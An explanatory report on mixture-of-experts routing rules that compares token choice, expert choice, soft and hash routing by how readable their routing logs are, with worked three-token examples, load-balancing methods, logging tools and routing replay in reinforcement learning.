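# How readable are routing decisions in mixture-of-experts models? Token choice, expert choice, soft routing and hash routing compared

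## What routing is, and what it means to read it

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a routing rule that determines which experts process which tokens. Tokens are the units the model processes, such as words or word fragments in text and patches in an image. An ordinary, or dense, network runs every token through all of its parameters, while an MoE model runs each token through a fraction of them, between 2 and 15 percent in the work that *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites. Designers can therefore add parameters to an MoE model while adding little computation. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls the design the dominant choice for scaling large language models.

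Routing also produces an allocation, which a dense network doesn't have. It lists which tokens went to which experts and with what weights, and anyone who runs the model can store it as a routing log. Four families of routing rules produce the allocation in different ways. In token choice, each token goes to the experts that score highest for it. In expert choice, each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. Soft routing blends tokens, or the experts themselves, instead of selecting among them. Hash routing looks up each token's expert in a table fixed before training. A reader would learn different things from the four kinds of log, and sometimes very little.

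### The layer that routing changes

Most current MoE language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts. Self-attention moves information between positions, so that the hidden state at "bank" comes to differ according to whether "river" or "loan" stood earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately, with the same weights for every token. Both parts deliver their results by addition. In the notation of Herbst and colleagues, where $r^{(l)}$ is the hidden state entering block $l$,

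$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}.$$

An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network because most of a model's parameters are there. In Google's PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, 90 percent are in the feed-forward layers (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*). The MoE layer typically has 8 to 128 feed-forward networks, called experts, each with its own weights. Not every block needs an MoE layer, and the most common arrangement reported in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) is to replace every other feed-forward network. A token is still routed many times as it passes through the model. Each layer numbers its experts separately, so expert 5 in one layer has no connection with expert 5 in the next.

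The usual learned router is small. It is a single matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Multiplying the matrix by a token's hidden state $x$ gives one raw number per expert, $h(x) = W_r x$, and the softmax function turns these into positive scores that sum to 1:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{h(x)_j}}.$$

The values $p_i(x)$ are the affinity scores. The router then keeps some set $\mathcal{T}$ of experts, and the layer sums their outputs, weighted by their scores: $y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$.

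The $x$ in these formulas is the hidden state, which already includes context from self-attention. Fedus and colleagues note that learned routing therefore depends on earlier inputs as well as the current token. If a log shows that "bank" went to expert 12, a reader can't conclude that the router sends "bank" there in every context.

### Where the idea came from

Routing predates the transformer by a quarter of a century. In 1991, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, proposed training several small networks together with a gating network, the predecessor of the router, to reduce interference between subtasks. A single network that has to learn different subtasks on different occasions learns slowly because the weight changes for one subtask disturb the others.

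Earlier systems of this kind had blended the experts' outputs and penalised the error of the blend, $\lVert d - \sum_i p_i o_i \rVert^2$, where $d$ is the desired output, $o_i$ the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ its share. Under that penalty each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave behind, and many experts end up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues penalised each expert separately, $\sum_i p_i \lVert d - o_i \rVert^2$, so that each has to produce the whole answer by itself. An expert that does better than the weighted average on some case gains responsibility for it, and one that does worse loses it. The system drifts towards one expert per case. (In the reported simulations they used a variant of this formula that learned better.)

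They tested it on four vowels spoken by 75 people. The input for each recording was the first two resonance frequencies of the voice, and each expert could draw only a straight line between classes. In the simulation they plotted, one expert learned to separate [i] from [I], and two others divided up the boundary between [a] and [A]. The remaining experts went unused, and in every run only two or three stayed in use. The mixture of four experts and a conventional network with a similar number of parameters both classified 90 percent of the test cases correctly, but the mixture needed about half as many passes through the data.

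One can draw that system's entire allocation on a sheet of graph paper, and early writers expected something similar. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, observed that methods that handle each region of the input separately, such as lookup tables, tend "to yield interpretable representations". They presented their design as a way to combine the advantages of such methods with those of a single global network. In their demonstration, the system had to identify either what object was in an image or where it was. A simple one-layer expert always ended up with the "where" task and a larger expert with the "what" task. This division was very clean, but the gating network's only input was a label for the task, so a person had already drawn the distinction that the allocation showed.

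The modern form dates from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which put a layer with up to thousands of experts inside a language model and ran only a handful of them at each position in the text. It too reported that the experts made sense, describing them as "highly specialized based on syntax and semantics". The evidence is a list of the highest-scoring contexts for three of the 2,048 experts in one layer of an English-to-French translation model. Expert 381 has words for research and innovation, expert 2004 has words for speed, and expert 752 has the article "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical" and "play a leading". These examples are striking, but they don't show what else the three experts received or what the other 2,045 did.

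Shazeer and colleagues also found that, without correction, their gating network kept choosing the same few experts, because favoured experts train faster and so gain still higher scores. In a 256-expert model, the busiest expert carried nearly 18 times the average load, and test perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 39.8. Adding load balancing, a penalty on uneven use, reduced the busiest expert's load to between 1.07 and 1.47 times the average and perplexity to about 35.6. This complicates later attempts to read a router, because some of the routing pattern in a log comes from training the model to use experts evenly, regardless of what the tokens were about.

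Despite these complications, people have continued to hope that routing can be read. Lasy and colleagues say this seems to follow naturally from specialisation, since if one expert handles medical text and another mathematics, a person should be able to read the routing. They add that efforts based on this idea have generally failed, and propose that each expert covers a collection of unrelated fine-grained features. Herbst and colleagues are more optimistic, though they also reject the idea that each expert covers one broad subject.

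### One table for all the rules

The four families look unlike each other in their usual descriptions, which makes them hard to compare. Liu, Blondel and colleagues (2024), in *Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts*, give a formula that puts them side by side. Picture a table with a row for each token in the group that the layer processes together and a column for each expert. Divide each expert's column into a fixed number of input positions (this number is the expert's capacity). Every cell holds two weights. The dispatch weight $D$ gives how much of the token goes into that position, and the combine weight $C$ gives how much of the position's output comes back to the token. For token $t$ the layer's output is

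$$y_t = \sum_{r} \sum_{c} C[t,r,c] \; f_r\!\Big(\sum_{s} D[s,r,c]\, x_s\Big),$$

where $r$ runs over experts, $c$ over the input positions of an expert, $s$ over all the tokens in the group, and $f_r$ is expert $r$. The inner sum is a recipe for one expert input. The expert processes what the recipe yields, and the outer sums collect the results for token $t$.

In token choice and expert choice, every dispatch weight is 0 or 1, so a filled position contains exactly one token and the inner sum reduces to that token's hidden state. Token choice compares scores along a token's row, while expert choice compares them down an expert's column. Soft MoE, the main form of soft routing, uses fractional dispatch weights. Each input position receives a weighted average of all the tokens, with dispatch weights that sum to 1 over the tokens. Each token then receives a weighted average of all the outputs,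 with combine weights that sum to 1 over the positions.

Hash routing belongs with the 0-or-1 rules, where Liu and colleagues put it, though it stretches their formula a little. They define the weights as functions of the hidden states, but hash routing needs only the token's identity. It also has no scores to use as combine weights, so the expert's output can simply be given weight 1. The one method that doesn't fit is parameter merging, which averages the experts' weights into a single network and runs only that. Cai and colleagues class it as soft routing, along with Soft MoE, but no token goes to any expert, and the table shrinks to a list of how much each expert contributed to the average.

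The dispatch and combine weights can come from different calculations. In one token-choice router that Liu and colleagues tested, the dispatch weights come from scores adjusted so that every expert gets an equal total, while the combine weights come from the plain softmax. Image-classification accuracy was about one percentage point higher with this router than with one that used the adjusted scores for both. Someone reading a log that keeps only one score per token and expert would then be misled about either why the token went to that expert or how much the expert's output counted.

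Fedus and colleagues describe other rules, including some that solve for the best assignment over the whole table at once and one that picks two experts at random for each input.

### Three tokens and three experts

A small invented example makes the differences between the rules easier to see. Suppose a layer has three experts, E1, E2 and E3, and has to process the three tokens "the", "bank" and "rates". A learned router has produced these affinity scores:

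| Token | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "bank" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "rates" | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Each row sums to 1 because the softmax divides a total of 1 among the experts for each token. The columns don't have to sum to 1, and here they sum to 1.30, 0.75 and 0.95. A routing rule then uses the scores to decide which experts process which tokens, and different rules produce different allocations from the same nine scores.

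### Four tests of legibility

This report compares routers by legibility, meaning how well a person can read an allocation, because "interpretable" covers too many things to be much use here. Legibility breaks down into four questions, each a matter of degree.

- Record: is there a short, exact account of who processed what? A list of one or two expert numbers per token is short. A full grid of fractions is just as exact and much longer.
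- Dependence: what else in the input or the batch could have changed the allocation? One finds out by holding a token fixed, altering something around it and running the model again. The fewer the things that matter, the easier it is to say why the token went where it did.
- Meaning: can a person say what kind of input an expert receives? To measure this, researchers write a description of the expert and check how well a reader who has only the description can predict the expert's inputs. In recent work the reader is usually another language model.
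- Effect: does the allocation help explain the output? If an expert had computed something else, or nothing, would the model's answer have been different?

The 1991 vowel system does well on all four criteria. Its routing record consists of a few proportions per recording, which depend only on two input frequencies. The experts correspond to pairs of vowels, and the expert with the largest share supplies most of the answer. In a large transformer, doing well on one criterion does not imply doing well on the others.

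A routing record can be accurate without showing what the decision depended on. Under token choice, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the procedure goes through the tokens in order and gives each its preferred expert unless that expert is already full. A token late in the batch can therefore be denied its preferred expert because of an unrelated sentence that somebody else submitted. The log will correctly record which expert processed the token, or that none did, but not that the cause lay outside the token's own sentence. Soft MoE avoids this problem because it mixes tokens only within a single input, but its record is much longer.

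With hash routing, dependence can be about as simple as possible without the experts having any meaning. If the table that assigns tokens to experts is random, as in the version Fedus and colleagues describe, a token's expert depends only on the token's identity, and the words that share an expert have nothing in common except their entry in the table. Such an expert would probably still have a large effect, because it does all the feed-forward work for its words in that layer, so effect doesn't guarantee meaning either.

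A routing decision can also be meaningful yet have little effect. Herbst and colleagues point out that selection by the router only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token. The expert may return a vector close to zero, which barely changes the token because the layer adds its result to the hidden state. An accurate description of everything an expert receives may therefore describe a component that contributed almost nothing to a given answer.

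## Token choice: each token picks its experts

Many current MoE language models use token choice, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3 and, outside its first few layers, DeepSeek-V4. The router sends each token to the k experts with the highest scores for it, so the result of each decision is a few integers, about as short a record as a learned router can produce. But the record grows over many layers, and it omits some of what influenced each decision.

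### From scores to output

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, write out the steps as Qwen3 performs them. The router takes its raw numbers $s_i$, one per expert, finds the $k$ highest and marks their experts in a mask $I$, a row of zeros with exactly $k$ ones. A softmax over the marked experts alone gives the weights,

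$$g_i = \frac{I_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\, e^{s_j}},$$

and the layer sums the experts' outputs with these weights. Experts with a weight of zero never run.

The formula given earlier applies softmax to the scores of all the experts and then selects the top k. Selecting first and applying softmax only to the chosen experts picks the same ones, because softmax preserves the order of the scores, but it gives them different weights. In the three-token example, "rates" has softmax scores of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, so with k = 2 both methods choose E3 and E2. Softmax before selection gives them weights of 0.45 and 0.35, while softmax after selection gives 0.56 and 0.44. With k = 1, softmax after selection always gives the chosen expert a weight of 1, so the weight column of the log is useless.

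Softmax also makes the experts compete, since one expert's score can rise only if the others' fall. Some models score each expert separately. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open-weight models from DeepSeek, replaces the previous version's sigmoid with $\sqrt{\ln(1+e^{s})}$. Both functions rise with $s$, so the experts' ranking doesn't change. But a sigmoid never exceeds 1 and the new function has no upper limit, so a reader can't compare affinity scores between the two versions.

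### Balancing the load

With k = 1, "the" and "bank" in the example go to E1, "rates" goes to E3, and E2 is idle, even though it was the second choice of both "the" and "rates". If E2 stayed idle throughout training, it would never learn anything. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025), a paper on a toolkit for building MoE models out of existing ones, calls such experts dead.

The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty added to the training objective. A common form is

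$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ that expert's average affinity score, and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. In the example the fractions are 2/3, 0 and 1/3 and the average scores are 0.43, 0.25 and 0.32. Leaving $\alpha$ aside, the penalty is 1.18, compared with 1 for perfectly even use. Training can't nudge $f_i$ directly, because a token either goes to an expert or doesn't. It lowers the average scores of the busy experts instead, here mainly E1's. Chamma and colleagues warn that a badly chosen $\alpha$ can hurt the model's performance or make training unstable.

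The newer remedy, which *DeepSeek-V4* takes over from its predecessor, replaces that loss with a bias for each expert, a single number that training lowers while the expert is overloaded and raises while it is underused. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when it selects experts, but not when it computes their weights. Suppose the biases in the example are −0.20 for E1, +0.05 for E2 and 0 for E3. "The" now scores 0.30 for E1 and 0.35 for E2, so it moves to E2. "Bank" and "rates" stay where they were, so each expert has one token. *DeepSeek-V4* also keeps a slight penalty on imbalance within a single sequence.

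Routing decisions are easier to interpret with the bias than with an auxiliary loss. The bias is the same for every token, so anyone with the model's parameters can subtract it and see that "the" would otherwise have gone to E1. The effect of an auxiliary loss can't be subtracted afterwards, because it is mixed with everything else the router learned in its matrix. Even with the bias, a log alone can mislead. A log of the second allocation would list "the" under E2 with a score of 0.30, and someone who saw only that would wrongly conclude that E2 scored highest.

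Neither remedy guarantees that an expert's tokens will fit into the memory set aside for them, so some systems also limit how many tokens each expert can take. This limit, called the capacity, is usually a little more than an even share, which is the number of tokens times k, divided by the number of experts. In the example, an even share is one token. Suppose each expert can take only one, the tokens are assigned in the order "the", "bank", "rates", and a token goes to its next choice when an expert is full. "The" goes to E1. E1 is then full, so "bank" goes to E3, and "rates" ends up in E2 because E3 is full too. If "bank" had come first, it would have gone to E1, "the" to E2 and "rates" to E3. In simpler systems, a token whose first choice is full gets no expert in that layer.

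### What a log holds and what it leaves out

The shortest log of the original allocation is the list 1, 1, 3. A fuller log also includes the weights. Both logs are exact but omit information a reader might want.

Near misses are the easiest of the log's omissions to fix. For "bank", the router scored E1 at 0.60 and the second choice at 0.30. The scores for "rates" were closer, at 0.45 for E3 and 0.35 for the second choice, but the log records only the chosen expert's index in both cases. Storing the best rejected score as well would add one number per token and layer and show which decisions were close.

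Shared experts are missing from the log for a different reason. Some models, including DeepSeek-V4, have one or more experts that process every token, so the router makes no decision about them to record. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models, each token goes to six routed experts and one shared expert. A log with six indices per token therefore omits the shared expert, which may have contributed more than any of the six.

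The log also doesn't include what the experts computed, and Herbst and colleagues point out that this may be close to nothing. Finding out what they computed requires a separate recording or an intervention on the model.

### How much a log could contain

OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and sends each token to 8 experts per layer. This produces 8 × 16 = 128 expert indices per token, or 64,000 for a page of 500 tokens.

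There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts out of 64, so the expert indices from one layer can carry up to $\log_2 \binom{64}{8} \approx 32$ bits. That is twice the roughly 16 bits needed to identify one token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Across sixteen layers, the indices can carry up to about 513 bits.

These figures are upper bounds. A layer reaches 32 bits only if all 4.4 billion combinations are equally common, and the total reaches 513 only if the layers also choose independently. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, measured how far gpt-oss-20b falls below its upper bound. That model sends each token to 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, so the same calculation gives 363 bits. When they counted how often each combination occurred in real text, the sum across layers was 206 bits. Even that is too high, because layers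 often carry the same information and the sum counts it more than once. They also warn against treating any of these numbers as the amount of information about the token's identity, since the choices also reflect context.

### Reading the text back from the log

The same study tested whether the text can be recovered from the log. Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in pieces of 32 tokens. For each token and layer, they stored only the four expert numbers, as an unordered set, without weights, scores, hidden states or expert outputs. They then trained networks to predict the tokens from these sets and tested the networks on 10 million other tokens from the same collection.

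Earlier work had limited success recovering tokens from their expert numbers with logistic regression. A small three-layer network, given one token's expert numbers at a time, predicted the correct token from a vocabulary of 201,088 in 63.1 percent of cases. The correct token was among its top ten predictions 84.3 percent of the time. A larger network, a transformer given the expert numbers of all 32 positions together, predicted 91.2 percent of tokens correctly.

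The gap between the two results has at least two possible causes. Hidden states carry context, so the routing choices at one position contain information about tokens at other positions. The larger network also learned from 100 million tokens of English which words tend to occur together, so it could infer an uncertain word from its neighbours. The reported accuracies don't separate these effects, so the 63.1 percent is the cleaner measure of what one token's routing reveals by itself.

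Nuriyev and Kulp also replaced a random share of the expert numbers with wrong ones, to imitate an eavesdropper with poor equipment. The decoders became less accurate as the errors increased, but could still recover some of the text. These results cover fairly narrow conditions. The decoders used all 24 layers, the best result is for 32-token pieces, and nobody tested a decoder trained on one model on another. Within those limits, the advice to protect a stored routing log as carefully as the text is sound. Nuriyev and Kulp list several ways such a log could leak, such as through a model split between machines with different owners, or through measurements of a chip's power use.

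None of this makes the log readable to a person. The decoder learned its mapping from 100 million examples, and that mapping is spread over its weights, with no description of what expert 12 in layer 7 does. If random hash tables assigned each word four experts in each layer, almost every word would still have its own pattern across the 24 layers, and a decoder could recover the text almost perfectly by looking the patterns up. High recovery therefore shows that routing varies reliably with the token, but not that the variation means something a person could describe.

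### What can change a choice

In theory, token choice without a capacity limit routes each token using only that token's hidden state, which reflects the token's context but not the other texts in the batch.

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Ma and colleagues explain that the software may choose a different order depending on the hardware or on how many requests it is handling at once. In a dense network, this usually changes the results only slightly. But in an MoE model, if two experts are almost tied for the last of the k places, a tiny difference in their scores decides which one runs.

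One test compared expert choices in two programs that should agree. SGLang, a program for running models, generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Megatron, a program for training them, then processed the same text with the same weights. About 10 percent of the routers chose different experts, and 94 percent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The average token differed in about 6 of the model's 48 layers. The choices may well differ less often when one program reruns its own text.

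Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, traced the effect through DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Zhu changed only how the layer adds up the outputs of a token's six routed experts, by shuffling the order of the terms and varying the rounding. With the prompt "why the sheep", one variant shifted the scores in a later router by at most 0.014. The scores of the sixth and seventh experts there were about 0.003 apart in the normal run, and in the variant expert 143 replaced expert 225. The generated text stayed the same for four more tokens, then placed the sheep in "the fold" in the normal run and "the pen" in the variant.

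Zhu repeated this with three prompts, 64 sets of shuffled orders for each prompt, and four rounding schemes. Under three of the schemes, the routing differed from the normal run in all 192 cases. Under the fourth, which rounds each expert's output as the model normally does but keeps the running total at higher precision, the routing never changed. In each of the first three schemes, between 14 and 31 of the 192 runs produced the same eight tokens as the normal run despite the different routing. Two people could therefore get the same answer from the same model but have different routing logs.

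The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Zhu chose the orders, ran everything on one desktop processor, and didn't freeze the routing to check whether the switched experts caused the change in the text. Engineers can also remove much of the problem. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software routines that give the same results at any batch size and make training and inference agree to the last bit. Without such routines, it is safer to save the log during the original run, because a log made later by feeding the same text back through the model may list experts that had no part in the answer.

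### Tools that store and display routing

Routing decisions have become easy to log. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, can return the ID numbers of the experts chosen for every token at every MoE layer along with its answer, according to its *routed experts replay* documentation. This covers both the prompt and the generated text. The documentation's example has 40 MoE layers and 22 experts per token, so a 100-token prompt with a 50-token answer would produce 132,000 ID numbers. The returned arrays don't include the routing weights.

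132,000 numbers are too many to read, so display tools have to summarise them. MixtureKit's tool averages each expert's weight over all the layers and colours each token by the expert with the highest average. Users can also view selected layers or percentages for each expert. Chamma and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit on models for Egyptian Arabic, which people write in both Arabic and Latin letters. They trained one copy of a base model on each script and merged the copies into an MoE model, so "expert 1" in every layer comes from the same copy.

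The colours are informative because of that history. In a model trained as an MoE from the start, each layer numbers its experts independently, so averaging the weights of every "expert 1" combines experts that may have nothing in common but their number. The tool would still produce coloured text, which might look quite convincing. For such models, it is better to inspect one layer at a time.

### Replaying routing in reinforcement learning

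Much of the recent work on routing logs uses them to improve reinforcement learning, not to interpret the model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One program usually generates the answers and another does the training. The two can pick different experts for the same token, which is the mismatch that Ma and colleagues measured, and this interferes with training. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report by RadixArk on its training system, gives an example in which experts 2 and 7 help to produce a token, but the training program's router picks 2 and 8. The update then changes expert 8, which had no part in the answer, instead of expert 7.

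Ma and colleagues address this by recording the mask during generation and reusing it in training. The recorded mask replaces $I$ in the formula for the weights, while the scores $s_i$ still come from the training program, so the router can keep learning. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced the KL divergence between the two programs' predictions from 0.0015 to 0.00075, compared with 0.00064 for a dense Qwen3 model. Most of the MoE model's extra disagreement therefore came from the choice of experts. They report that reusing the mask also prevented the collapses that otherwise ended some training runs, but reduced speed by 3.45 percent.

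Recording which experts each token picks adds less than 3 percent to generation time, since the model has to make the choices anyway, but the records take up a lot of storage. *T1* (2026), a report on training an agent to work in a computer terminal, gives a figure of 1,536 bytes per token for a model with 48 layers and 8 experts per token. At that rate, a session of 33,000 tokens needs about 48 megabytes, hundreds of times more than the text itself.

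Researchers disagree about how much replay helps. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) cautions that replay may introduce bias, whether it reuses the generating program's choices or those the training program made with the older weights. After an update the router might choose different experts, but replay keeps optimising the old combination. *Router Drift Control* (2026) works out how this distorts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. RadixArk left replay off in its demonstration run, and *Miles v0.1* notes that replay may do little when generation and training run at the same time, because many other things then cause mismatches.

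Replay also conflicts with load balancing, because the balancing penalty pushes the router to redistribute the choices that replay is meant to reproduce. *T1* therefore sets the penalty to zero.

Some of these stored records don't show the experts that the router ranked highest, so anyone using them to understand a model should first check how they were made. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately tries other experts during generation and records those. *PR2* (2026) stores a prediction of which experts the router will favour after the next few updates, so its record may include experts that never processed the token. Even the *T1* records contain a few substitutes. If a position has no record, the software copies the one before it, though only at positions that don't affect training.

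Other systems use routing logs to plan how work is divided among processors. *RoutePack* (2026) uses them to count the tokens sent to each expert in each layer, then moves experts between processors so that none is overloaded. Each token still goes to the same expert, even if that expert has moved. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes a similar approach for shared experts, whose work can go to the least busy processor without changing the router's choices. A record of which processors were active is therefore a poor substitute for a routing log, unless it also shows where every expert was at the time.

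## Expert choice: each expert picks its tokens

Token choice needs a penalty or a bias to keep the experts evenly loaded. *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for either by having each expert pick the same number of tokens. The loads are then always equal, but which experts process a token depends on the other tokens in the group.

### The algorithm

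The router computes affinity scores as in token choice. The number of tokens that each expert takes, its capacity, is

$$k = \frac{n \times c}{e},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $e$ the number of experts and $c$ the capacity factor, which is the average number of experts per token. (In token choice, k counted experts per token. Here it counts tokens per expert.) With 2,048 tokens, 64 experts and $c = 2$, each expert takes 64 tokens.

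Each expert then ranks all the tokens by their scores for it and keeps the top k. As before, the layer sums each token's expert outputs, weighted by its affinity scores. Several experts may pick the same token. If no expert picks a token, its hidden state passes through the layer unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues compared this rule with top-2 token choice, using the same compute per token. Expert choice reached the same perplexity in less than half the training steps, without a balancing penalty.

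In the three-token example, a capacity factor of 1 means each expert picks only its highest-scoring token. E1 picks "bank", with a score of 0.60. E2 and E3 both pick "rates", with scores of 0.35 and 0.45. No expert picks "the", even though it scores 0.50 for E1, higher than "rates" scores for E2 or E3.

Now replace "rates" with "closed", and suppose its scores are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The allocation changes completely:

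| Expert | "the bank rates" | "the bank closed" |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | "bank" | "closed" |
| E2 | "rates" | "the" |
| E3 | "rates" | "bank" |

In a left-to-right model, "the" and "bank" have the same hidden states in both phrases, and therefore the same scores. Yet "the" has gained an expert, and "bank" has moved from E1 to E3, for which its score is half as high. Token choice with k = 1 and no capacity limit would have sent both words to E1 in both phrases.

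### What an entry depends on

An expert-choice log is as short and exact as a token-choice log. With $c = 2$, it has the same number of entries as a top-2 token-choice log. It also records how many experts picked each token, a number that token choice fixes in advance.

Explaining an entry is harder. To see why "bank" went to E3, a reader also needs the other tokens' scores for E3. It would help a lot to log each expert's cutoff, the lowest score it accepted in that group. E1's cutoff was 0.60 in the first phrase and 0.70 in the second, so E1 picked "bank", which scored 0.60, only in the first. With the cutoffs in the log, a reader could check every entry and see the near misses, but would still need the whole group to explain the cutoffs themselves.

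An expert may pick from a group of tokens that come from unrelated texts. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that these tokens compete for places, so the model is deterministic only for the batch as a whole. The same sentence can go to different experts when it is batched with different text. Token choice with a capacity limit has this problem only when an expert is full. Under expert choice it affects every entry in a routing log, so anyone who wants to reproduce the log has to keep the entire batch.

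An example with three tokens exaggerates the effect, because one word rarely matters much in a large group. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, report that a cutoff's variation between batches is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a group of $N$ tokens. Going from 2,000 tokens to 512,000 would therefore make the cutoffs about 16 times steadier. Tokens that score close to a cutoff can still change experts.

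### Tokens that no expert takes

Token choice with a capacity limit drops tokens when popular experts are full. Zhou and colleagues found that the excess could reach 20 to 40 percent for some experts. The share of tokens that get no expert at all may be lower, because with k = 2 a token dropped by one expert may still be processed by the other. Meanwhile, less popular experts have unused capacity.

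Under expert choice, no places go unused. If a token gets no expert, it is because other tokens took more than their share of places, as "rates" did in the example. Puigcerver and colleagues say that in their vision models, several experts often select the same token while other tokens get none.

If each expert picked its tokens at random, a share $(1 - c/e)^e$ of tokens would be dropped, meaning no expert would pick them. With 64 experts, that is about 37 percent for $c = 1$ and 13 percent for $c = 2$. The share is higher when experts have similar preferences and lower when their preferences differ. A blank in an expert-choice log is therefore ordinary, and it means only that other tokens ranked higher with every expert.

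A shared expert guarantees that every token gets at least one expert. Sun and colleagues found that adding one lowered their models' loss by roughly 0.02. They suspect that without it, some tokens get no expert in the early layers, which leaves later routers with less information.

### Why ranking fails when a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, so when it chooses experts for "bank", it can't rank "bank" against the next word, which doesn't exist yet. In training the whole text is available and the ranking works, but a token's routing can then depend on later words. In the example, "bank" goes to E1 if the next word is "rates" and to E3 if it is "closed", so its routing reveals the word the model is learning to predict. A model that learns to use this clue will do worse when it has to write without it.

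Estimates of how much information can leak vary widely. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that counts every possible selection and puts the maximum at more than 50 bits per token, for a model with nine MoE layers and an average of 2 out of 16 experts per token. They then show that the limit is much lower in practice. A token's own score and the expert's cutoff determine each decision, so the leak through one expert can't exceed the 16 or 32 bits that store the cutoff for the whole group of tokens. That is almost nothing per token in a group of half a million, but it could matter more if the group is one short text.

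Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit text generation directly, and suggest putting the tokens of one text into separate groups. A token's routing would then no longer depend on later tokens in its own text, but all the tokens it competes with would come from other people's texts. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token* that selecting experts across different users' inputs can leak private information.

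Models that receive their whole input at once, such as image classifiers, don't have the future-token problem. For text, researchers have looked for ways to let the number of experts vary per token without ranking tokens against each other.

### Predicting the ranking

*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) applies expert choice with a single expert, a complete transformer block including self-attention. The top k tokens in each text go through the block and the rest skip it. In the best setting, every other block works this way and processes only 256 of 2,048 tokens.

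Two methods can predict whether a token will make the top k without using future tokens. One adds a training penalty that pushes the router's output above 0.5 for tokens in the top k and below 0.5 for the others, which affects the main training objective by 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The other trains a small separate network to make the prediction from a token's hidden state. This network soon becomes at least 97 percent accurate. Always answering "no" would be right 87.5 percent of the time, so the network removes about three quarters of that baseline's errors. On 500 million tokens of held-out text, switching from the top-k ranking to the predictor made the model only slightly worse.

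With either method, an entry in a generation log can again be read on its own, because whether a token enters the block depends only on its own hidden state. Training logs record the true ranking instead, and the two kinds of log will differ on a few tokens in every hundred.

### One budget for the whole text

Wen and colleagues replace the quota per expert with one total per text. A text of $T$ tokens with an average of $K$ experts per token has $T \times K$ places, which go to the token-expert pairs with the highest scores in its table. In "the bank rates" with $K = 1$, the three highest scores are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, so "the" and "bank" go to E1 and "rates" goes to E3. In "the bank closed", all three words go to E1. The method also gives every token at least one expert and at most $K + 2$.

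While generating text, the model keeps the routing scores of all earlier tokens. The token at position $m$ gets an expert for each of its scores that ranks among the top $m \times K$ so far, and later tokens can't change the result. OLMoE fine-tuned this way averaged 31.5 on five tasks, compared with 29.7 for ordinary top-8 routing. With an average of two experts per token, the gain was larger, from 14.5 to 22.0.

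This makes an entry partly readable on its own. A token always goes to its highest-scoring experts, so its scores determine the order in which experts qualify. How many qualify depends on the scores of all earlier tokens in the text. Two tokens with identical hidden states could get six experts after one passage and nine after another. To explain the number, a reader needs the earlier scores, or at least the cutoff at that position, but not future tokens or anyone else's text.

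### A fixed threshold for each expert

Expert Threshold routing, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, replaces the changing cutoff with a stable one. Each expert $i$ has a threshold $c_i$, and it processes token $t$ whenever the token's score $r_{t,i}$ exceeds the threshold. During training, the threshold follows a running average of the cutoffs that expert choice would have used:

$$c_i \leftarrow 0.999\, c_i + 0.001 \times (\text{the } k\text{th highest score for expert } i \text{ in this batch}).$$

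The average takes thousands of steps to settle, so the first 4,000 steps use ordinary expert choice. After training the thresholds stay fixed.

Suppose the thresholds have settled at 0.55 for E1, 0.33 for E2 and 0.40 for E3. Then "the" gets no expert, "bank" gets E1, and "rates" gets E2 and E3, as under expert choice. If the last word is "closed" instead, it goes to E1 and the assignments of "the" and "bank" don't change. E1 now has two tokens and the other experts have none. This method makes each decision independent, but the loads are equal only on average over a large amount of text.

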